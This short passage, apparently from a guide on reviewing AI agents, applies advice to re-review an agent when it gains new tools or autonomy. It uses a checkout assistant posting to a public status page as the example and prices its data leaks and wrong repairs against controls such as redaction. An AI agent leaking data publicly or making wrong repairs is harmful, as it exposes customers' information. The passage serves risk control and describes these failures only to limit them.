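OpenAI advises companies to review an agent again whenever it gains new tools, data access or autonomy. The checkout team can do this by updating the affected rows. For example, if the team lets the assistant post to the public status page, the chance of a wrong repair stays the same, but each leak could reach anyone on the internet. At an average of $30,000 per leak, the original leakage loss would be $480,000, and redaction would be worth $24,000 per day, more than any other control in the table.
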